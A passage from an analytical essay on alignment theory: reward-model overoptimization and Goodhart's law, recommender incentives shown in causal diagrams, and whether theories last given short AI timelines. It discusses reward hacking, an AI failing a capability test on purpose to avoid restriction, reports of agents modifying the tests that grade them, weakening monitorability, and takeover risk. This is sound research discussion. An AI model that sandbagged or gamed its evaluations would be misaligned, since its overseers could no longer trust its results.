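- *Extremal*: among extraordinarily tall people the usual relationship breaks down, perhaps because many have bad joints.
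- *Causal*: thicker soles make a player taller but no better.
- *Adversarial*: candidates who know the rule lie about their height.

The Goodhart categories do not predict when a proxy will start to fail, or how badly. Suppose a company wants to know whether it can safely train a model against the same reward for another week. The categories give it four possible reasons to stop, but no way to tell whether any of them applies yet.

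### Adding a distribution of errors

To get a forecast, we can assume that the proxy score U is the true value V plus an error X that is independent of V. If V and X are both normally distributed with mean zero, the expected true value of something that scores *u* is

*u* × Var(V) ÷ (Var(V) + Var(X))

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) uses this formula as a model of regressional failure. If the true value and the error both have variance 1, the expected true value is *u*/2, so a response that scores 10 is worth 5 on average. If the error variance is 4 instead, the expected true value is *u*/5, so the same response is worth 2 on average. A developer who trusts the proxy will get less than the score suggests, but in both cases a higher score still means a higher expected true value, so there is never a reason to stop optimizing the proxy.

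That forecast depends on the shape of the error and on its independence. The table keeps V standard normal and changes the error.

| Proxy score | Normal error, variance 1 | Normal error, variance 4 | Heavy-tailed error | Normal error, on bad responses only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.83 | 1.61 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 0.6 | 1.00 | 1.37 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 1.0 | 0.83 | −1.26 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 2.0 | 0.41 | −1.23 |
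| 100 | 50.0 | 20.0 | 0.04 | −1.04 |

A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the chance of an extreme value falls more slowly than any exponential. The heavy-tailed column uses Student's *t* distribution with three degrees of freedom, in which doubling a large error makes it only about eight times rarer. When the true value and the error are both standard normal, a score of 10 most likely comes from a true value of about 5 and an error of about 5. When the error is heavy-tailed, the same score most likely comes from a response with an ordinary true value and a huge error. In that case, the expected true value rises and then sinks back towards the average as the score increases.

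In the last column, the proxy is exact except for responses with a true value between −3 and −1, whose scores have normally distributed errors with variance 4. Almost all the very high scores then come from bad responses, and choosing the top scorer does worse than choosing at random.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, call the law *weak* when further optimization is useless and *strong* when it is harmful, and they prove that which case occurs depends on the tail of the error distribution. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* drops the assumption that errors are independent of true value and finds that the form of the dependence also matters. The last column is a simple case of this, since its errors have light tails and all the harm comes from where they occur.

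### Heavy tails and the usual safeguard

Many companies train language models by *reinforcement learning from human feedback*. People compare pairs of responses, a *reward model* learns to predict which one they would prefer, and training pushes the language model towards responses that score highly. Since the reward model makes errors, developers usually penalise the language model for moving far from its original behaviour. They measure the distance by *KL divergence*, which is zero if the new model gives every response the same probability as the old one, and grows as formerly rare responses become common.

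Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that this safeguard can fail completely when errors are heavy-tailed. Suppose the probability that the original model's response has an error above *t* is 1/*t*³, so that errors above *t* average 1.5*t*. A new model produces such responses with probability 10/*t* and otherwise behaves as before, so its average score rises by about 15, however large *t* is. The KL divergence is 0.15 if *t* is 1,000 but only 0.0003 if *t* is a million, because the new model then changes just one response in 100,000 and the rest are exactly as good as before.

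With light tails, this trick requires a large divergence. If the original probability is e^(−*t*), the same gain requires a divergence of about 15 in both cases. Kwa and colleagues also prove that if the error is light-tailed and independent of true value, and true value has no upper limit, then relaxing the penalty lets the expected true value grow without limit.

The result about heavy tails shows that bad models with a low divergence exist, but not that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues think training would more likely raise the score and the divergence together. They also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. One model's scores for 16,000 language-model responses were roughly normally distributed. They also searched for strings of text with extreme scores. A language model that used the highest-scoring string they found in 1% of its responses would gain less than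 0.03 points, at a divergence of more than 13. This is decent evidence of light tails, although the search covered only a tiny part of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible strings.

Independence is the less plausible assumption, and Kwa and colleagues think it fails in practice. They give an example in which errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of true value, but occur only in responses with a true value between −1 and 1. The highest scores then come from these middling responses. As the required score rises, the expected true value tends to 1, not to 0 as Kwa and colleagues say, because the better of the middling responses need a smaller error to reach any given score. Their point still holds, since the gain is limited in a way it would not be if the errors were independent.

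### The curves of 2022

Gao and colleagues had already tested the model with independent normal errors, and it failed. Human judgements are expensive, so they replaced human judges with a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, which labelled 100,000 pairs of responses. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels and used them as proxies. They then optimized a language model against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

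They optimized in two ways. In *best-of-n*, the language model writes *n* responses and the researchers keep the one with the highest proxy score. The other method was reinforcement learning. Writing *d* for the square root of the KL divergence, they found that these curves fitted the gold score:

best-of-n: *d*(α − β*d*)

reinforcement learning: *d*(α − β log *d*)

Here α and β are constants that depend on the proxy. In best-of-n, the gold score peaks when *d* is α/2β and returns to its starting level when *d* is α/β. For example, if α is 1 and β is 0.25, the gold score peaks with about 150 responses to pick from and is back at its starting level with 24 million.

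Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for *n* up to 1,000. They then ran the experiment up to 60,000, and the formula correctly predicted the new results. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so they could be optimized further before the gold score fell. A larger language model gained less from optimization, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence as a smaller model's.

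Independent normal error can't explain the fall in the gold score, because it implies that the score never falls. Gao and colleagues interpret α as partly reflecting regressional failure and attribute β mostly to extremal failure. In extremal failure, for instance, a reward model might learn from ordinary answers that longer is better and keep rewarding length after it stops helping. But Gao and colleagues found the formulas by trying out curves on the data and applied the categories afterwards. They did not run an experiment to separate one category from another.

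Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that errors depend on true value, but they allow that OpenAI's reward models may have had heavy-tailed errors instead. As the table shows, either could make the gold score rise and then fall. Measuring how far the score falls could tell them apart. Independent heavy-tailed error returns it to the original model's level in the limit, while an error concentrated in bad responses can take it well below that level.

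### What later experiments have changed

Researchers have since found the same rise and fall in quite different settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) covers methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model. The formula for reinforcement learning also fitted these methods when GPT-4 judged quality, but a quadratic in *d* fitted about as well, so the general shape is better established than the exact formula.

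In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), the reward came from rubrics, which are lists of criteria for a good answer. When a model was trained on medical questions, its score on a separate, harder test peaked at 31.2% around step 240. By step 600, the proxy reward had climbed to 72%, but the score on the harder test had fallen. On science questions, the test score fell 22 points from its peak.

But the pattern is not universal. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) describes an analysis by Khalaf and colleagues, who found conditions for four shapes: steady improvement, a rise followed by a fall, immediate decline, and decline followed by improvement. An imperfect proxy can even be harmless. If it scores every response exactly 5 points too high, it still ranks them perfectly, so picking the best of a million does no damage. Gao's curves show only that certain proxies failed in a certain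 way, so the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) goes too far in treating them as proof of Goodhart's law.

The largest advance concerns data. Gao and colleagues found that more comparisons helped, but could not find a clean rule for how much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive one. They assume that the true value of each response is an independent draw from one normal distribution. The best of N such draws exceeds the average by at most √(2 log N) standard deviations, and M comparisons involve at most 2M responses. Someone who has only the comparisons to go on therefore cannot gain more than roughly

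√(2 × the smaller of log M and K)

standard deviations, where K is the KL divergence the developer allows. (The full version also includes the share of responses that are relevant to a given prompt.) Doubling this ceiling means raising M to its fourth power, from a thousand comparisons to a trillion, as well as allowing four times the divergence. Once K passes log M, the ceiling stops rising, and more optimization brings only more risk. This comes closest to answering the company that wants another week of training.

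Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of up to 4 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy with noiseless labels, the square root of log M accounted for 99.2% of the variation in the best gain, log M for 99.0% and M for 57.1%. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that returns to data diminish very quickly, but much weaker evidence for the square root, although the results for the larger proxies do support it. Aouad and colleagues have not tested the rule on human preferences or on a language model trained against the proxy.

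The assumption behind the rule is false, because two responses that differ by a comma have nearly the same value. The rule still produced an accurate curve, so the experiment is the reason to trust the forecast in this case.

### Proxies that leave something out

Instead of a distribution of errors, a 2020 model by Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell assumes that people care about several features of the world, that the proxy counts only some of them, and that all of them compete for limited resources. Maximizing the proxy then drives every omitted feature to its lowest possible value, because an optimizer could raise the score by taking resources from any omitted feature still above that value.

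In *Against Proxy Optimization*, a philosophical critique forthcoming in 2026, Neth asks when optimizing a proxy makes things worse. In one example, true value is *x* + *y*, where *x* is happiness and *y* is beauty. Neither can be negative, and resources limit 2^*x* + 2^*y* to 20. True value is highest, at about 6.64, when both are about 3.32. An optimizer that counts only happiness ends with *x* at about 4.25 and *y* at zero. If the world began with 3 of each, true value falls from 6 to about 4.25. If it began with 2 of each, true value rises slightly, from 4 to about 4.25.

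Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell tried to guarantee that maximizing a proxy causes harm by assuming a technical condition called compactness. Neth objects that this condition is too weak, since it holds for both starting points. It is also too strong, because it excludes any measure of value with a limit on how bad things can get, and proxies can fail under those measures too. Neth instead proposes *Actual Balance*, which requires that some omitted feature is currently above its minimum and that every achievable world with that feature at its minimum is worse than the present one. Under this condition, maximizing the proxy must eventually make things worse.

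The reasoning is valid, but the condition is very close to the conclusion. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell had already proved that the omitted feature ends at its minimum, so Actual Balance only needs to add that any such ending is worse than the present. Confirming that requires knowing a good deal about true value. A policymaker can still use the condition to look for something that the metric omits and whose complete loss nothing else could make up for.

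Neth stresses that these results hold only in the long run, and that predicting how soon the harm arrives requires more assumptions about the path of optimization. Among other things, Neth suggests stopping when true value starts to fall, which requires knowing when it does. *Better Call Reward* (2026) proposes tracking the correlation between proxy and true reward over a recent stretch of training. The correlation should stay near 1, and a drift towards zero or below is a warning. Developers can compute it only if they can measure true reward during training, and many use a proxy because they can't.

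Predicting how bad a failure will be requires another assumption. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, consider a highly capable agent that maximizes a fixed proxy for the value of outcomes. They assume that the values of different outcomes are independent, and derive a minimum number of bits of information about people's preferences that the proxy must contain for the result to be safe. This minimum is a factor that grows as safe outcomes become rarer, divided by the chance that the agent can bring about a given outcome.

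For example, suppose 1% of outcomes are safe, the agent must reach a safe one at least half the time, and each outcome has a one-in-a-billion chance of being achievable. The first factor is then about 2.3 bits and the minimum about 2.3 billion bits, or 290 megabytes, which is not prohibitive. Marklund and colleagues reach a prohibitive total by supposing that it might take terabytes to pick out even one safe outcome. Their forecast is alarming because of that figure and the assumption of independence, under which learning that one outcome is terrible gives no information about another almost identical to it. Gallow's readers criticised the same assumption. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and extend the theorem to groups of similar outcomes, but they still treat different groups as independent.

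Their later paper, *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026), makes the more basic point that theories of flawed objectives typically do not separate disappointing results from catastrophic ones. It proposes two reference values, one for the world with no AI deployed and another, usually far worse, for a course of events unrelated to what people want. These two values give researchers a scale for severity, which the Goodhart categories do not provide.

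### Posts, opinions and clicks

In a *causal influence diagram*, arrows run from causes to effects, and labels mark which variable the AI chooses and which one it is meant to maximize. Researchers still use these diagrams, for example in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026).

In an example from *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021), an AI chooses which posts to show a user and is rewarded for clicks. The posts affect the user's opinions, and both the posts and the opinions affect clicks. The designers want the AI to choose posts that suit the user's interests, but not to change the user's opinions to get more clicks.

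Everitt and colleagues say an AI has an *instrumental control incentive* on a variable if its influence on that variable changes how much reward it can expect. They prove that a diagram allows such an incentive exactly when some path of arrows runs from the decision, through the variable, to the reward. The path from posts to opinions to clicks meets this criterion. But "allows" means only that the incentive exists for some choice of numbers that fits the diagram.

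Suppose two websites both fit it. On each, every reader starts with moderate opinions. A political post leaves 60% of readers with extreme opinions and an apolitical post leaves 10%. The sites differ in how often people click:

| Post | Reader's opinions | Clicks on website A | Clicks on website B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political | Moderate | 20% | 38% |
| Political | Extreme | 50% | 38% |
| Apolitical | Moderate | 30% | 30% |
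| Apolitical | Extreme | 40% | 40% |

On both websites, political posts get clicks from 38% of readers overall and apolitical posts from 31%, so the best policy is to show political posts. To test for an incentive to change readers' opinions, we keep the political post but give readers the opinions they would have had after seeing an apolitical one. On website A, the click rate falls to (0.9 × 20%) + (0.1 × 50%) = 23%. Changing opinions therefore adds 15 percentage points to the click rate, so there is an incentive. On website B, the rate stays at 38%, so there is no incentive, even though the diagram still has every arrow.

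Records of clicks for each type of post would look the same on both sites. To tell the sites apart, researchers must measure how much each post changes opinions, and how much opinions change clicks when the post stays the same. They can measure the first by assigning posts at random. The second is harder to measure because something else, such as an approaching election, might make people's opinions more extreme and also make them click more, so comparing moderate and extreme readers of the same post could mislead. Researchers would have to measure such common causes or find a way to change opinions separately.

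Even then they would know only about the best possible policy. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019), which develops an earlier version of the framework, defines incentives partly to predict behaviour. But a trained recommender may never learn that extreme readers click more. Researchers could check whether it has by training one version on real clicks and another on a reward that readers' opinions cannot affect, then comparing the posts each version recommends.

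Everitt and colleagues suggest such a reward, in which the AI earns the clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's original preferences. This removes the arrow from changed opinions to reward. No other path connects them, so the AI has no incentive to change opinions, whatever the numbers are. On website A, the AI would now choose apolitical posts, since moderate readers click on those 30% of the time and on political posts only 20%. The redesign works only if the model predicts what the original user would click on, so developers cannot simply train it on clicks from people whose opinions have already been changed by earlier posts.

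On website B, the AI would keep showing political posts because moderate readers click on them more, and 60% of readers would still end up with extreme opinions. Everitt and colleagues make clear that the criterion does not cover side effects. They also concede that a diagram cannot show how strong an incentive is, and that whoever draws it must already know the causal relationships.

### How much of the forecast comes from the tool

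The categories of proxy failure did not produce any of these forecasts. The *u*/2 formula follows from two normal distributions, and the rule for preference data follows from independent draws. Gao and colleagues would still have had their curves if nobody had ever classified the ways that proxies fail.

The Goodhart categories showed where a forecast might stop working. Gao and colleagues did not think the models of 2022 were capable enough to manipulate a proxy deliberately, so they had not observed adversarial failure. They warned that their curves might no longer hold once models could do this, which they could not have learned from the curves alone. The warning matters more now, since Marklund and colleagues cite reports of AI agents that modify the tests used to grade them.

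The diagram contributed more. Without any numbers, it cannot establish that website A has a problem, but it does establish that the redesigned system has no incentive to change opinions for clicks. This prediction about the best policy holds for any click rates. The prediction is this strong because of the missing arrow, which amounts to assuming that changed opinions have no effect at all on the reward. Causal influence diagrams therefore assume little about how an AI works or how large any effect is, but every arrow left out is a strong assumption about the AI's surroundings. Developers can defend that assumption well when the missing arrow concerns a reward they designed, but much less well when it concerns how people form their opinions.

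## Whether tools with few assumptions last longer, and what lasting is worth

Causal diagrams and Goodhart categories need extra assumptions to produce forecasts. Their defenders expect the tools to outlast the forecasts, usually because the tools assume so little. A tool can last by staying true, by staying in use, or by continuing to change people's decisions, and it may do one of these without the others.

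A correct proof stays true however much it assumes, but it applies to the machines people build only if its assumptions describe them. Rice and Manheim (2022), in *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs*, note that a plan for reducing risk is weaker if it depends on many assumptions. If each assumption has an independent 90% chance of still fitting the AI of ten years from now, a tool with two assumptions has an 81% chance of still applying, and a tool with ten has a 35% chance. But how fragile the assumptions are can matter more than how many there are. Ten assumptions at 99% each give a tool a 90% chance, while a single doubtful one may give it 50%.

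Overseers, for example, have relied on models to write out their reasoning where a monitor can read it. But Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, written for the UK AI Security Institute, that many of the properties that let people monitor AI agents are weakening.

### Theories that faded and formulas that stayed

Catastrophe theory, which the mathematician René Thom made famous in the 1970s, assumes very little. It classifies the ways a smoothly changing system can jump from one state to another. If the system settles wherever some quantity such as energy is lowest, and depends on at most four outside conditions, there are seven basic types of jump, whatever the system consists of. Enthusiasts applied the theory to prison riots and stock-market crashes. Critics objected that many of these applications had little evidence, and most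 social scientists lost interest. The classification is still true, but few people now use it to decide anything.

A formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 has done much better, although it makes a strong assumption about human choice. It assumes that every option has a score and that the chance of someone preferring one option to another depends only on the difference between their scores, as in noisy rationality. Developers commonly use it to train the reward models used in reinforcement learning from human feedback.

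The formula fails when people disagree in certain ways. If a third of users rank three answers A, B, C, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B, then two-thirds prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. No scores can reproduce this, because A would have to score higher than B, B higher than C, and C higher than A. The best fit gives all three answers the same score and predicts an even split for each pair.

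The economist Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem, from about the same period, assumes almost nothing about what voters want. Arrow proved that no rule for combining individual rankings of three or more options into a group ranking can always meet a few modest conditions, including that nobody is a dictator. Roth's autumn 2026 graduate course at the University of Pennsylvania, *Mathematical Foundations of AI Alignment*, covers this theorem alongside methods for fitting scores to preferences. Both the general theorem and the specific formula have lasted, but the formula probably has more influence on the models companies build.

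General theories sometimes stay in use because people add assumptions to them. Mechanism design, a decades-old branch of economics, studies how to write rules for people who may hide what they know or want. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) extends it to AI agents whose preferences and abilities are both unknown, and adds the assumption that an agent can hide an ability but cannot fake one.

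Suppose an overseer restricts any AI that passes a difficult test. A skilled AI that values unrestricted use at 10 and restricted use at 4 will fail on purpose. The overseer can prevent this by offering a reward worth more than 6 for passing. Unskilled AIs cannot collect the reward because they cannot pass. If every agent could imitate every other, as in many older models, unskilled AIs would claim it too. The general theory was still useful, but this solution depends on a new assumption about what AIs can fake.

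### Other explanations for survival

There seems to be no systematic count of which alignment tools have lasted, so the argument that weak assumptions make them last depends on selected examples. Such examples can mislead because people forget failed theories. If researchers proposed 100 general theories and 20 specific ones, and a tenth of each survived, ten general theories and two specific ones would remain. Someone who looked only at the survivors might conclude that generality helps theories last, although both kinds survived at the same rate. A fair count would start with everything researchers had proposed by some early date, rate how much each proposal assumed, and only then check which ones people still use.

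A theory may also survive because it is too vague to refute, or because its supporters have several ways to defend it. Rice and Manheim found four arguments for Highly Reliable Agent Designs, the MIRI research programme that grew into much of agent foundations. They observe that supporters have sometimes used more than one of these arguments or left it unclear which they meant. If one argument fails, supporters can fall back on the others. That is reasonable if the others are good, but it makes the programme's survival weak evidence for any one of them.

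Some theories last because they are easy to teach. The reading list for Roth's course includes a paper with three brief proofs of Arrow's theorem, and a result that fits into one lecture has an advantage. But a tool can be easy to teach and still assume a lot. One example from the same course is the off-switch game, in which a robot that is unsure what a person wants can act at once, switch itself off, or let the person decide.

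If the robot's planned action is equally likely to be worth 10 or −8 to her, acting at once is worth 1 on average and switching off is worth 0. Letting her decide is worth 5 if she always allows the good action and stops the bad one. If she makes the wrong decision with probability *e* in either case, asking her is worth only 5 − 9*e*, and the robot does better to act at once when *e* is above about 44%. The game shows clearly why uncertainty can make a robot defer to people, but the result depends on how well the person judges. The game's place on a syllabus does not show that it guides the design of any real AI.

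These cases suggest that light assumptions help a theory to keep applying as AI changes, but do much less to keep people using it.

### How theory could lower risk

Calculation is the most direct way for a theory to reduce risk. *How theory can help AI safety* points out that Newton used his theory to calculate the paths of projectiles and the timing of tides. Engineers can choose how much detail to include in such calculations, from treating an object as a single point to modelling how each part bends. Dovetail does not expect agent foundations to produce calculations of this kind.

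The Alignment Research Center (ARC), another theory group, does hope to calculate the risk from particular models. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (Winer, 2026) describes a plan to detect structure in a model as training creates it and use that structure to estimate the probability of catastrophic failure. Developers would then train the model to lower the estimate.

Unlike ordinary testing, this approach doesn't require anyone to see a failure first. If a model fails once in a billion uses, a million tests have a 99.9% chance of revealing no failures. But suppose researchers discover that it fails only when three conditions inside the network coincide, each of which occurs once in a thousand uses. In a million tests, each condition would occur about 1,000 times, often enough to measure its rate well. Multiplying the three rates gives the failure rate of one in a billion.

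This multiplication assumes that the conditions are independent, as does the calculation for a car's two pedestrian detectors. If the conditions tend to occur together, the true rate could be thousands of times higher than the calculated one, and a million tests might not show it.

Each of ARC's estimates would apply to one network and one range of inputs, so developers would need a new estimate whenever they retrained the model. The method for making estimates could last much longer, so a durable theory could reduce risk through results that quickly go out of date.

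Theory could also help people design a safe AI. Rice and Manheim separate two arguments for theory, *precise specification* and *prediction*, using Demski's distinction between building agents and predicting them. A theory for precise specification has to work for only one safe AI and last until someone builds it, but a company must be willing to use that design. Daniel Dewey, who reviewed MIRI's programme for the funder Open Philanthropy in 2017, suspected that such theories might require too much of practical systems, and added that AIXI did not seem to have been applicable to real systems.

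A theory for prediction can work without companies adopting a particular design, but it has to keep working whenever they change their designs. Wentworth has said he wants a theory of this kind. He compares it to statistical mechanics, which in principle adds nothing to the laws governing individual particles but makes it practical to predict what huge numbers of them will do. His theory therefore has to last, whereas a theory for building one safe AI could be useful even if it applied to nothing else.

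Dovetail has more hope of giving designers rough guidance. Einstein's equation E = mc² showed how much energy matter contains, though not how to release it, and gave physicists a reason to study radioactivity further. Similarly, if theorists could describe an AI architecture that lets people correct it, engineers would know what to aim for. Dovetail also wants to work out what the future would be like under an AI that nearly maximises utility but has a slightly wrong idea of human values. Many researchers' beliefs about AI risk depend on this question, and nobody has a theorem that answers it.

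Dovetail expects many of its results to be about probabilities that shrink exponentially, but developers will also need to know how fast they shrink. If the chance that an AI resists correction is 0.5ⁿ after *n* rounds of training, ten rounds reduce it to 0.1%. If the chance is 0.999ⁿ, it is still 37% after a thousand rounds. Researchers would have to add assumptions to find the rate, and advice based on it would last only as long as those assumptions did.

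*Deconfusion*, MIRI's name for making concepts clearer, could help even if it produces no calculation or design. Long (2026), in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*, gives the example of safety engineers, who begin by drawing a boundary around the system they are responsible for. If they draw it too tightly, nobody will deal with some of the risks, and if they draw it too widely, they become responsible for risks they cannot control. The boundary of a car's brakes is fairly clear, but it is hard to say where an AI agent ends if it can rent computers and start copies of itself. Long argues that engineers who apply their usual methods to advanced AI will immediately run into problems that agent foundations researchers already study. This is a good reason to want clearer concepts, but it does not show that agent foundations will supply them. Ngo has pointed out that machine learning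 research may clarify the same concepts.

Even if theorists find the right concepts, most of the surrounding theory may not last. Yudkowsky wrote in 2016 that any technique people could adapt for a safe AI would probably have a very simple core, and that "complicated aspects will not carry over to real AIs later". On this view, elaborate theorems are useful mainly for finding that core.

Theory can also help researchers choose experiments. If a theory assumes that AIs cannot fake an ability, for example, researchers can check whether a weak model can pass a test by getting hold of the answers. In *Conceptual Research on AI Safety*, the computer scientist Conitzer asks whether people move a bit too easily between theories of abstract superintelligence and today's language models. One safeguard would be to test a theory's assumptions separately on each new model.

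A durable theory could also do harm. Wei Dai gave the possibility of speeding up AI progress as a reason for stopping his work on decision theory. A general account of how to build effective agents would help careless developers as much as careful ones for as long as it applied.

None of this settles how much of the field's effort should go to theory. Rice and Manheim point out that anyone who wants to make agent foundations the top priority must also argue that safety work on machine learning is unlikely to succeed. It is much easier to argue that theory will be somewhat useful, but that claim gives a funder little help in choosing between projects. Rice and Manheim found that most people in the debate favour supporting several approaches.

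### Whether there is enough time

Rapid progress in AI makes tools for current models go out of date sooner, which is a reason to prefer tools that will survive the next change of method. But if progress is so rapid that very powerful AI is only a few years away, theories that take a decade to develop will arrive too late.

Some recent forecasts give very short timelines for advanced AI. Paul Christiano, who heads ARC, said in November 2026 that he saw a high risk of an AI takeover within three years (Field, 2026, *'Sock puppets'*). In an interview, he put the chance of superintelligence within one year at about one in three if developers do not slow down (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). These are personal judgements, but they come from someone who has worked on AI safety at OpenAI and in the US government, and who leads a group that still depends on new theory.

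METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimated in the same month that AI capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the plausible range was about 1.3 to 3 times as fast, and AI itself probably caused most of the acceleration. Outsiders cannot fully check this estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses.

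If progress doubles in speed, a safety method that would have worked on new models for two years will work for only one. A theory that needs ten years of work will be ready in five only if AI speeds up theorists as much as it speeds up developers. METR's estimate is about the capabilities of Anthropic's models, so it doesn't show whether alignment theory is accelerating too.

Nesov (2025) argues in *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* that theory can be worth starting even if people will never have time to finish it, because AIs could continue the work. Partial progress would help people understand the problem, and so direct those AIs better. Nesov thinks this applies especially to agent foundations and decision theory, which are less likely to be useful soon than research on monitoring language models. A critic agreed that a half-finished paper is better than nothing, but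 guessed that short timelines still make such long-horizon research about ten times less useful. It also takes time away from work on the safety of existing models.

*Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), from the research group Forethought, offers one way to compare these views. It recommends considering both how probable each timeline is and how much a strategy would achieve if that timeline came true. The table applies this to a funder who thinks there is a 60% chance of powerful AI within three years. The values are invented and represent what one more year of a researcher's time would achieve.

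| Type of work | Value if powerful AI arrives within three years | Value if it arrives later | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiments on current models | 10 | 2 | 6.8 |
| Theory that AI researchers cannot use | 0 | 8 | 3.2 |
| Theory that keeps a tenth of its value | 0.8 | 8 | 3.7 |
| Theory that keeps three-quarters of its value | 6 | 8 | 6.8 |

With these numbers, theory is as valuable as experiments only if three-quarters of its value survives a short timeline. If the funder instead put the chance of powerful AI within three years at 30%, experiments would average 4.4, and theory would average 5.6 even if AI researchers could not use it at all. The values would also change as a field grew. If thousands of people already worked on current models and only a few dozen on theory, one more theorist might achieve more than one more experimenter.

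If AIs do the research, people still have to judge what they produce. Patel summarises Christiano as thinking that no current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence, and that the hope is for AIs to find a solution as they rapidly improve. Another participant in the debate about timelines suggested that existing theory could help human overseers assess the AIs' proposals, and found this the most persuasive argument for agent foundations. That argument holds only if progress is slow enough for people to examine the proposals before anyone acts on them.

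### What cheap proofs would change

AI may be able to take over proofs before the rest of theory, because a computer can check them. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, the mathematician Bessis describes how small a part of the work the proof can be. One of his best theorems took only a few pages to prove after the preliminary work, which was mostly rewriting a dozen or so old papers with slightly more general axioms. The hard part was sensing that a theorem of this kind should exist and finding definitions that made it easy to state.

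Mathematicians have long rewarded proofs, and Bessis thinks this worked because solving a famous problem usually required a new concept. He argues that AI has broken the connection between solving problems and developing concepts. Collas (2026), in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, similarly holds that machines now produce a real but narrow part of mathematics, and that this part was always what the work left behind.

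Bessis and Collas write about mathematics, but choosing definitions seems even harder in alignment. A definition in pure mathematics can be valuable without describing any physical object, whereas a definition of a safe AI has to match what people want from actual machines. If a theorist defines a safe AI as one that never prints any of 500 forbidden words, a computer can confirm a correct proof that an AI meets this definition even if the AI helps someone poison a reservoir.

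Making proofs easier to produce could still help theorists choose their assumptions. *How AI is reshaping discovery in maths and physics* points out that people who translate an informal argument into a form a computer can process often have to state assumptions they had left out, and may discover errors. AI could also show which assumptions a theorem needs. If a theorem has ten, there are 1,024 possible combinations, including all and none. An AI could look for a proof or a counterexample for each one, which would be very tedious for a person. A safety team could then use the version of the theorem whose assumptions it had the best evidence for.

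Faster proofs might also lead to better concepts. Bessis quotes the mathematician Peter Scholze, who says that nobody can find the right definitions by pure thought, and that researchers need problems that require a new concept to solve. With faster proofs, they could try many more definitions on each problem. They would still need evidence about real AI systems to decide which definitions describe those systems.

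The time saved depends on how much of the work is proving theorems. If a theory would take ten years, seven to find the concepts and assumptions and three to prove theorems, instant proofs would reduce the total to seven. If testing definitions quickly also halved the conceptual work, the theory would take three and a half years, still longer than the three years in Christiano's warning.
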